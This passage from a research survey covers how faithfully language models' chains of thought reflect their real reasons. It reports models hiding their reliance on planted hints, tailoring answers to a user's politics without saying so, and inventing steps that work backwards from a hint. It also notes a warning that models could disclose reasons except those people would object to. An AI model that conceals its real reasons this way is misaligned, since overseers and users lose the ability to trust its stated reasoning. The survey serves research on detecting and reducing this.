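| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 67.9% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 96.8% | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 79.8% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 87.7% | 79.4% |
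| All | 74.4% | 69.7% |

The gap is largest for the professor's opinion. A chain of thought might mention what the professor believes, work through the question as if from scratch, and arrive at the professor's answer. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, while a stricter judge may decide that the text presents the answer as the model's own conclusion. Both readings are defensible, because mentioning a hint is different from admitting to having relied on it. The choice of method can also change how models rank. Qwen3.5-27B came first of the 12 models when Young combined the phrase search with a panel of three other language models, but seventh by Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts. The Anthropic figures of 25% and 39% therefore can't serve as a baseline for measuring progress in other studies.

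Young found almost no relation between size and acknowledgement across the 12 models. This seems to conflict with the results of Siegel and colleagues, but they compared models within the same family, while most of Young's models came from different families with different training. Of the two sizes of OLMo that Young tested, the larger did better (81.0% against 56.9%). Whether a model acknowledges a professor's opinion may also depend more on how its developer trained it to treat users and authorities than on its general ability.

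All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers. Hints that help a model may be much less likely to appear in its reasoning. Young cites Cornish and Rogers's study of logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A model that follows a helpful hint can usually find a sound argument for the answer, and it may then give that argument without mentioning the hint.

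These rates also apply only to the chain of thought. As Young's keyword search showed, replies to the user often leave the hint out.

### Hints that arrive through a tool

Many models now work as agents that read emails, documents and notes through software tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether models acknowledge a user's preferences when they come from such sources. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the cue was that the user is liberal or conservative. The researchers put the cue either in the user's message or in a tool's output. They either summarized the preference plainly or supplied raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer it.

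They tested 15 open models with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion weights. For answers that took the user's side, they measured how often the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer. This is stricter than checking for a mention of the user's politics, since a chain of thought could contain both that mention and an argument for the user's side without connecting them.

Every model stated the decision less often when the preference came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, even though the cue was worded identically. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model also stated the decision less often when it had to infer the preference. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between user messages and tools by no more than 7 points in either direction.

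Some of the answers that appear to follow a cue may not depend on it. Depending on the condition, models took the user's side in 43% to 58% of the cases that Gema and colleagues counted. Users were evenly split between two opposite sides, so answers that ignored the cue would match it about half the time. The researchers reduced this problem by including only cases where the model gave no firm opinion without the cue, but a model might still have formed its opinion for another reason. The comparison between tools and user messages is more informative than the rate for either alone.

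Neither study covers the leading closed models. With OpenAI's, outsiders could check only whether the summary of the reasoning mentions a hint.

### Ordinary questions without planted hints

Exam questions rarely contain planted hints, so models might treat a hint differently from the influences in ordinary text. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) avoided hints in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* by asking the same question in two directions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. Exactly one of the two answers should be "yes". If a model keeps answering "no" to both, something other than its stated reasons is probably influencing the answers.

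In one pair, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash about the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When they asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, the model correctly answered "no", because India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. When they asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts. One of its rationales was that "south of" means little for places on different continents. In other pairs, models changed the facts between answers, such as a film's release date.

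The researchers built 4,834 such pairs and had each model answer every question ten times with step-by-step reasoning. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to all questions of that type leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 percentage points.
- It did worse on the question whose correct answer went against that leaning.

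| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

The last figure represents only two pairs. Reasoning models did much better than most others, but a larger reasoning budget didn't help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had slightly more unfaithful pairs with up to 64,000 tokens of thinking than with 1,024, because it sometimes invented reasons for an answer where it had declined to answer with the smaller budget.

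DeepSeek-R1's 0.37% is compatible with the Anthropic study, in which it left 61% of influential hints unacknowledged, because the two figures are shares of different things. The Anthropic figure is a share of the answers that a hint had changed, while Arcuschin and colleagues give a share of all question pairs, in most of which no bias decided the answer. The low rate shows that such biases seldom overrode the best models' reasoning on simple comparisons, but not that those models would disclose a bias when it did.

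Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge another explanation for the inconsistent pairs: changing the order of a question may change which facts a model recalls, and those facts may then determine the answer. If so, the stated reasons could be the real ones. However, they could partly detect the models' tendency to answer "yes" or "no" from their internal states before any reasoning began, which is evidence against this explanation. When they repeated the test with many more answers per question, an average of 76% of the unfaithful pairs still met the conditions.

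Other natural influences on a model's decisions matter more to the people affected. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had language models propose features that might sway decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions, then tested whether changing each feature affected the decisions of seven models. The researchers flagged features that had a statistically significant effect but that the chains of thought didn't cite as a reason. These included gender, race, religion and ethnicity, which earlier research had identified by hand, and less obvious features such as fluency in Spanish and the formality of an applicant's writing.

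### Asking the model what would change its answer

Researchers can also ask the model to edit the text, rather than inserting a word themselves. In Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, a model first classifies a film review or a pair of e-SNLI sentences. It then edits the text as little as possible, with the aim of changing its own answer, and classifies the edited text. If the answer changes, the edit counts as faithful.

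Across ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1 billion to over 70 billion weights, larger models succeeded more often. Size and success had a correlation of 0.87, and the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Larger models also made more of their edits in passages that people had marked as important.

This agrees with what Siegel and colleagues found about size, but a model may need little self-knowledge to succeed. A model that knows what a favourable review looks like can turn "terrible" into "wonderful", and any competent classifier, including the model itself, will then give the opposite label. When the researchers told models to identify the key evidence before editing, the explanations became more plausible but less faithful: the edits were smaller and closer to the passages people had marked, but they changed the models' answers less often.

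### What a failed or passed test shows

A rationale that fails the counterfactual test has left out something the answer depended on. The rationale about the man sweeping the ground, for example, doesn't mention the building's colour, which changed the answer. This is strong evidence that the rationale is incomplete, but it doesn't prove that everything in it is false. The word "greyish" may have worked indirectly, by changing how much weight the model gave to the sweeping. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they think a rationale should still mention the word, because the model would have answered differently without it.

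Some failures are also measurement errors. Most word-insertion tests search the rationale for the inserted word or another form of it. A rationale for the "secretly" question that said Jordan hid the work would fail such a test, even though it gives the right reason.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence. The rationale could mention a word only while calling it irrelevant, and the search would still count it. The test might show that "secretly" mattered and that the rationale mentioned it, but not whether other parts of the question, such as the colleague, the report or the office, also played a part. It can also miss reasons that overlap. If the question already stated that Jordan planned to take credit, inserting "secretly" wouldn't change the answer, even if the model would have relied on the word without that clue.

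A model could also do well by common sense alone. Most people would expect "secretly" to matter in a question about motives and would mention it in an explanation. A competent model's answers tend to change in response to the same words that people consider important, and it has learned to write rationales that people find convincing. Its rationales could therefore mention the influential words without using any information about how it reached the answer. Siegel and colleagues raise this possibility, and it may explain part of larger models' advantage. They point out that the cases that matter most for safety are those where people wouldn't approve of a model's real reasons, and ordinary commonsense questions don't include such cases.

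More generally, the test compares outputs with other outputs. Parcalabescu and Frank's *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) observes that researchers usually don't know the process behind a model's answer, so they change the input and judge the explanation by what happens to the answer. The paper argues that such tests measure self-consistency, which a faithful model should have but an unfaithful one could have too.

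### Training models to pass

Cheah and colleagues used the test as a training signal for two open models with about 8 billion weights each, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. They inserted either random words or hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A" into training questions from e-SNLI and Social IQA. For each model, they selected insertions so that half changed its answer. A model that always or never mentions the insertion is therefore right only half the time.

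The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to train the models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. Before training, the models' replies had almost no relation to whether it had. Afterwards, the correlation for random words was 0.537 for Llama and 0.552 for Qwen. But when the trained models were asked to explain their answers, without being asked about the insertion, they still failed to mention the influential words and often wrote that the word had made no difference.

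The researchers then used reinforcement learning on the rationales themselves. For each question with an insertion, the model wrote 16 rationales for its answer, and each earned a reward according to a simple rule:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathcal{M} = \mathcal{I} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An output therefore received the reward if its rationale mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer, or left out one that had not. As in the training of DeepSeek-R1, the model became more likely to write outputs that received higher rewards than the others in their group. The table shows Phi-CCT after training, measured on new questions from the same datasets.

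| Insertion | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.536 | 0.404 |
| Hints | 0.664 | 0.607 |

Before training, the scores were close to zero. The improvement carried over to questions from ComVE and StrategyQA, where the highest score was 0.691. For hints, the paper prints the same figures (0.664, 0.607 and 0.691) for supervised training too. This may be a copying error, so the results for random words are a safer basis for comparing the two methods.

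Training on one kind of insertion transferred only weakly to the other. After training on random words, Llama scored 0.178 on hints, which suggests that it had learned a little about disclosing influences in general. Training on hints didn't help it with random words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. The models apparently learned mostly to disclose the kind of insertion they were trained on, so training a model on adverbs may not teach it to disclose the effect of an applicant's gender or religion.

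Cheah and colleagues looked for signs that the models were exploiting the reward. The rationales didn't copy more of the question, but they became shorter, especially when they didn't mention the insertion. A shorter rationale is less likely to mention the insertion unnecessarily, but it may also leave out context that a reader needs. The researchers didn't measure whether people still found the rationales convincing or whether the models' answers became less accurate.

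The researchers labeled which insertions were influential before training and never updated the labels, although training changes a model's answers as well as its rationales. An insertion that used to change the answer may no longer do so. Some of the improvement may therefore come from answers shifting to match the old labels rather than from better disclosure.

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses simulatability as a training signal. A second language model reads the chain of thought for a question that contains a misleading cue, and predicts what the first model would answer without the cue. If the prediction is right, the chain of thought counts as faithful and serves as a good example in training; otherwise it serves as a bad example. The method can reward a chain of thought that acknowledges the cue in any wording. The researchers train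 on six cues and test on six others to see whether the model also discloses influences it wasn't trained on.

Siegel and colleagues warn that if developers reward a model for both faithfulness and human approval, it could learn to give faithful explanations except when people would object to its real reasons. A test with random adjectives wouldn't detect this, because people are unlikely to object to an answer that depends on a word like "greyish".

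## Does the answer depend on the rationale?

A model that explains first might answer the hamburger question by writing "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" and then choosing "have fun". A researcher can change the rationale to "Hamburgers are delicious" and see whether the model switches to "tasty". If the model answers first, this experiment is impossible, and researchers can only test whether the answer and the rationale came from the same computation.

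### Rationales written after the answer

Wiegreffe and colleagues devised two tests of this kind for their T5-Base joint models. In one, called robustness equivalence, they added random noise to the numbers that represent each input word. As the noise grows, the model gets more answers wrong, and its rationales become less useful to another model that predicts the gold label. If the answers deteriorated at a much lower noise level than the rationales, or vice versa, the two could not be closely linked.

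On CoS-E v1.0, the answers and rationales both broke down when the variance of the noise rose from 15 to 20. At 15, the model still answered the hamburger question with "have fun" and gave a valid reason. At 20, it output fragments of the question instead of an answer, followed by "a hamburger is a hamburger". They also broke down together on CoS-E v1.11 and e-SNLI.

The other test, feature importance agreement, checks whether the input words that matter for the answer also matter for the rationale. Wiegreffe and colleagues measured a word's importance by how strongly a tiny change in its representation would affect the model's output:

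$$a_{\text{answer}}(x_i) = \sum_{k \in \text{answer}} \left\lVert \nabla_{x_i}\, l_k \right\rVert_1 \qquad a_{\text{rationale}}(x_i) = \sum_{k \in \text{rationale}} \left\lVert \nabla_{x_i}\, l_k \right\rVert_1$$

Here $x_i$ is the list of numbers that represents input token $i$, and $l_k$ is the model's score for the $k$-th token of its output. The gradient $\nabla_{x_i} l_k$ shows how sensitive that score is to each number in the list, and the norm adds up the sizes of these sensitivities.

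Such scores can be misleading, so the researchers first checked them by retraining. They masked the 10%, 20% or 30% of tokens with the highest scores in every example, trained a new model on the masked data, and compared it with a model trained on data with the same share of tokens masked at random. They retrained because a fall in accuracy might otherwise only mean that the gaps disrupted the model. Masking the tokens that scored highest for the answer lowered accuracy more than random masking did, so those tokens did matter.

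Masking the tokens that mattered most for the rationale also lowered answer accuracy more than random masking did, though less than masking the tokens that mattered most for the answer. Masking the answer's top tokens likewise made the rationales worse. These results held on all three datasets.

Wiegreffe and colleagues describe both properties as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Two separate models, one for answering and one for explaining, might also pass, because heavy noise makes the question unreadable for both and both would need the words "hamburger" and "friends". The test was also easy to pass, because the words only had to matter more than random ones. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank object that Wiegreffe and colleagues set loose thresholds for similarity and didn't test how much their design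 choices affected the result.

Parcalabescu and Frank propose a finer measure, CC-SHAP. It estimates each input token's contribution by hiding many combinations of tokens and measuring how the output's probability changes. It does this for the answer and for the explanation, then compares the two sets of contributions. A score of 1 means they have the same proportions, and 0 means they are unrelated. For explanations written after the answer, the averages for 11 open models ranged from −0.19 to 0.25 on e-SNLI, ComVE and a set of questions about ambiguous pronouns. The models apparently used the input quite differently when they answered and when they explained. Some of that difference may be harmless, because a grammatical sentence about a scene requires words that don't affect the answer.

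Dhaini and colleagues apply an editing test to explanations written either before or after the answer. They minimally edit the explanation to support another answer, then give it to the model in a new session with the original question. If the model switches to that answer, they count the original explanation as faithful. For an explanation written after the answer, this shows only that the model would follow such an explanation if it came first.

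### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

When a model writes its reasoning before the answer, researchers can directly test how the reasoning affects the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's chains of thought averaged four sentences.

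In the truncation test, researchers cut the chain of thought after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. In the mistake test, another model rewrote one sentence to contain an error, and the original model continued from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2% of the population. When the error changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the choices, and picked 4.67%.

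For each test, they plotted how often the model still gave its original answer against the share of the reasoning that came before the cut or the mistake. The scores below are the area above that curve. A score of 0 means the answer never changed, and a higher score means the answer depended more on the reasoning.

| Task | Truncation | Mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
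|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
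| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on the three science datasets. How often the reasoning changed the answer had little to do with how much it improved accuracy. On LogiQA, for example, it often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point.

Two further tests checked whether the reasoning helps for reasons other than its content. Lanham and colleagues, like Wei and colleagues before them, replaced the reasoning with dots to see whether extra tokens alone would help, and accuracy didn't rise on any task. The choice of words might also encode useful information beyond their meaning, so the researchers had another model paraphrase the beginning of the reasoning without seeing the question. Accuracy stayed almost the same.

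*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) tests whether an answer depends on the chain of thought by replacing the whole chain with a single "..." and counts the chain as faithful if the answer changes. The paper applies this test to chains that had failed a hint test, since reasoning can leave out a hint and still influence the answer.

Lanham and colleagues also compared model sizes by checking how often the answer changed when the model had to answer without written reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion weights changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. On addition problems, answers changed less often when the model was larger or the problem was easier. A larger model can often answer without written reasoning, so removing it makes less difference. These results don't conflict with Siegel and colleagues' finding that larger models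 did better at mentioning the words that had influenced them.

A low score doesn't prove that the written reasoning is false. A model that can add 264 and 964 without writing anything down might still write steps that match what it does internally, and cutting those steps wouldn't reveal the match. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to see how the model actually reasoned.

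### Did the model repair the error or ignore it?

The mistake test has another ambiguity. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the reasoning, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it.

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, came across this problem when they separated the influence of the question from that of the reasoning. They started with a question such as "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" and made a second version that replaced Vulcan with Neptune. The correct answer then changes from "no" to "yes", because Neptune, like Poseidon, is a god of the sea. GPT-4 wrote reasoning for both versions. If $Y_{ij}$ is a model's answer to question $i$ with the reasoning for question $j$, and 0 stands for the original and 1 for the altered version, then

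$$\text{indirect effect} = \text{Acc}(Y_{00}) - \text{Acc}(Y_{01}) \qquad \text{direct effect} = \text{Acc}(Y_{00}) - \text{Acc}(Y_{10})$$

A large indirect effect means that the answer depends on the reasoning, and a large direct effect means that it depends on the question. On GSM8K word problems, the indirect effect was 56.3 points for ChatGPT but only 21.0 for GPT-4. Paul and colleagues read GPT-4's output and found that it often treated the altered steps as wrong and then wrote correct ones, which partly explains the stronger model's lower score.

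Reasoning models repair errors even more often. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights, on problems in mathematics, science and logic that every model had already solved. They interrupted each model's own chain of thought at one of five points, made one of seven changes, and let the model continue eight times:

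- Two changes kept the reasoning correct. One added a step by another model, and the other paraphrased everything so far.
- Two added noise, in the form of random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia.
- Three were misleading: a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, or the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic.

A model counted as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations reached the correct answer. Most models were robust on nearly all problems, whatever the change. The smallest model was the least robust, and early changes reduced robustness more than late ones.

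The models' text suggests that they were repairing errors rather than ignoring them. The researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying by nine into a model's reasoning on a problem about a two-digit number with a 5 placed in front of it. The model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the equation in the problem. After a passage about slavery, it wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number. For eight of the nine models, a wrong step made the chain of thought 9% to 32% longer, compared with 0% to 14% after a correct step by another model. The ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about five times as much after either kind of step.

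Paraphrasing reduced accuracy most consistently, even though it preserved the meaning. In unedited reasoning, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt about what came before. The paraphrases removed many of these doubts, and the models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in only about 8% of sentences. Several models also wrote much less. Lanham and colleagues had found that paraphrasing made little difference, but their model wrote only about four sentences per question. In a long chain of thought, words such as "wait" may prompt the model to check its work. On the logic problems, adding "Wait" after an early switch to an unrelated topic raised the share of robust results by 20.5 percentage points.

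Recovery also depended more on which model continued the reasoning than on the reasoning it was given. QwQ-32B was robust on 97.1% of problems when it took over an altered chain from the smallest model, while the smallest model was robust on only 67.1% when it took over from QwQ-32B. QwQ-32B could already solve all of these problems, so a correct answer from it is weak evidence about whether it needed the earlier text.

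*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserts arithmetic errors such as "3+4=6" into a model's reasoning, then checks both the rest of the reasoning and the final answer, because the answer alone can't show whether the model repaired the error. If the reasoning keeps the error but the answer is right, the model must have corrected or bypassed the error without writing that it did. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026), models detected edits to their own reasoning with accuracy only modestly above chance, and often not significantly so. When a model writes "wait", it has probably detected an error but not that someone else inserted it.

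### The same models under different tests

Which models appear faithful also depends on the test. Parcalabescu and Frank ran eight existing tests and CC-SHAP on the same 11 models, with 100 questions per task. For five of these tests, the table shows the share of e-SNLI explanations rated faithful.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Falcon 40B, chat version | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 53% | 4% | 46% | 0% |
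| Dots instead of reasoning | 57% | 25% | 69% | 0% |
| Inserted mistake | 58% | 13% | 52% | 0% |
| Paraphrase | 47% | 67% | 51% | 100% |
| Misleading hint | 1% | 1% | 21% | 100% |

GPT-2's results show that a single test can mean little. The model almost never changed its answer, so it failed every test where a faithful model's answer should change and passed every test where the answer should stay the same. Its accuracy with reasoning was 37%, close to guessing, so it probably had little reasoning to be faithful to. The exact percentages are also uncertain, because models write different explanations on each run and most test results vary with the explanation.

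These disagreements fit Parcalabescu and Frank's argument that such tests measure self-consistency, not faithfulness. A model could use separate sets of weights to answer and to explain and still produce consistent outputs, or use the same weights for both and produce inconsistent ones. Parcalabescu and Frank include their own measure in this criticism, although they think it comes closer to the model's inner process because it tracks how the model uses its input.

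### Evidence from inside the model

For a few simple tasks, researchers have compared a model's explanation of how it reached an answer with the computation that produced the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a second model that approximates Haiku but uses 30 million "features", many of which represent a recognisable concept, such as Texas. They then mapped which features activated which others as the model produced an output, and tested the map by changing those features in Haiku.

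When researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, features for Texas became active and led to "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". Like editing a written rationale, this tests whether the answer depends on an intermediate step, but here Claude never wrote the step down.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of this research for general readers, gives a clear example of an unfaithful explanation. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one path in the network estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the school method of adding the digits in columns and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating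 explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own method for doing it. Similarly, the joint models learned to explain from human-written rationales but had to develop their own methods for reaching answers.

Other models don't seem to add the way people do either. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of helix, and proposed that the models add by rotating it.

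Anthropic also examined reasoning that came before the answer. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, Claude's written steps were faithful, and features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64, were active. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that led there, so the answer shaped the reasoning even though the reasoning was written first. Later studies of models' internal states have found broader evidence of this kind, including the 2026 finding that researchers can often predict a model's final answer before it has written any reasoning.

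This evidence is more direct than any test of outputs, but it covers very little. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those they saw only a small part of the computation. According to Anthropic, a person needed several hours to understand the model's computation on a prompt of a few dozen words, while a reasoning model's chain of thought can run to thousands of words.

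### Making the answer depend on the rationale

A strict pipeline makes the answer depend on the rationale by hiding the question, which lowers accuracy. Researchers have tried to get a similar dependence while letting the model use the question.

Wang, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *PINTO*, used two models. GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion weights, received seven worked examples and wrote a rationale for every answer choice. A fine-tuned T5-Base then scored each choice using the question and the rationale for that choice. To stop T5 from ignoring the rationales, the researchers also trained it on damaged ones, either hiding the rationale completely or replacing 30% of its tokens with random ones. For these examples, they changed the target from certainty about the correct answer, $Q$, to a mixture with the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every choice the same probability:

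$$Q' = (1-\epsilon)\,Q + \epsilon\,U$$

For example, with five choices and an ε of 0.5, the target probability for the correct answer would fall from 100% to 60%. T5 therefore learned to be less confident without a good rationale.

PINTO answered 61.7% of CommonsenseQA questions correctly, compared with 58.7% for T5 without rationales. Its leakage-adjusted simulatability was 24.2, compared with 18.8 for the same system without the extra training. But its answers depended only weakly on the rationales. When Wang and colleagues replaced the rationales with ones written for a different question, accuracy fell by 2.6 points, compared with 0.9 without the extra training. PINTO also takes much more computation to run than T5 alone, because a model about 90 times larger has to write five rationales for every CommonsenseQA question.

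Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, changed how the model reasons without training it. The model splits a question into simpler ones. To decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, it first answers when each band formed (1996 and 2004), then answers "yes". In one version, the model writes all of this as a single text. In the "factored" version, it answers each subquestion in a separate session, without access to the original question. The table gives averages over four sets of questions for a model related to Claude 1.3.

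| Measure | Examples only, no reasoning | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one text | Subquestions in separate sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.7% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | – | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 16.6 points | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Answering the subquestions in separate sessions kept the user's suggestion out of them, which explains why the suggestion did less harm. It also required several calls per question and lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with chain of thought, about two-thirds of what chain of thought had gained over giving no reasoning. With subquestions in one text, accuracy hardly fell, but the suggestion misled the model more easily. The higher rates of changed answers are also ambiguous, because a model that answers subquestions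 separately can't compare them with the original question and so may be worse at noticing mistakes.

Paul and colleagues used training to strengthen the link. Their system, FRODO, has one small model that writes the reasoning and another that answers from the question and the reasoning. They trained the writer on pairs of correct and incorrect reasoning generated by a larger model, so that it learned to prefer the correct version. The answering model's training includes two losses that teach it to follow whichever reasoning it receives:

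$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} = -\log P(y_w \mid x, r_w) \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{counter}} = -\log P(y_l \mid x, r_l)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $r_w$ is correct reasoning that leads to the right answer $y_w$, and $r_l$ is altered reasoning that leads to the wrong answer $y_l$. A third loss trains the model to score the right answer higher with the correct reasoning than with the altered reasoning.

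FRODO didn't lose accuracy. With T5-Large, it answered 68.4% of StrategyQA questions correctly, compared with 63.6% for ordinary fine-tuning on generated reasoning. With a 3-billion-weight T5, altered reasoning lowered FRODO's accuracy by 39.9 points, compared with 32.2 for ordinary fine-tuning. On QuaRel, a set of questions about how quantities affect each other, the difference was only two points. FRODO takes extra work to set up, because a large model has to generate altered reasoning for the training questions and the model that writes the reasoning needs two stages of training.

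FRODO's training could also weaken the checking that lets reasoning models correct their own mistakes, because the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{counter}}$ rewards a wrong answer after wrong reasoning. Paul and colleagues call a model robust if it changes its answer when the reasoning changes, but von Recum and colleagues call it robust if it recovers and keeps the right answer.
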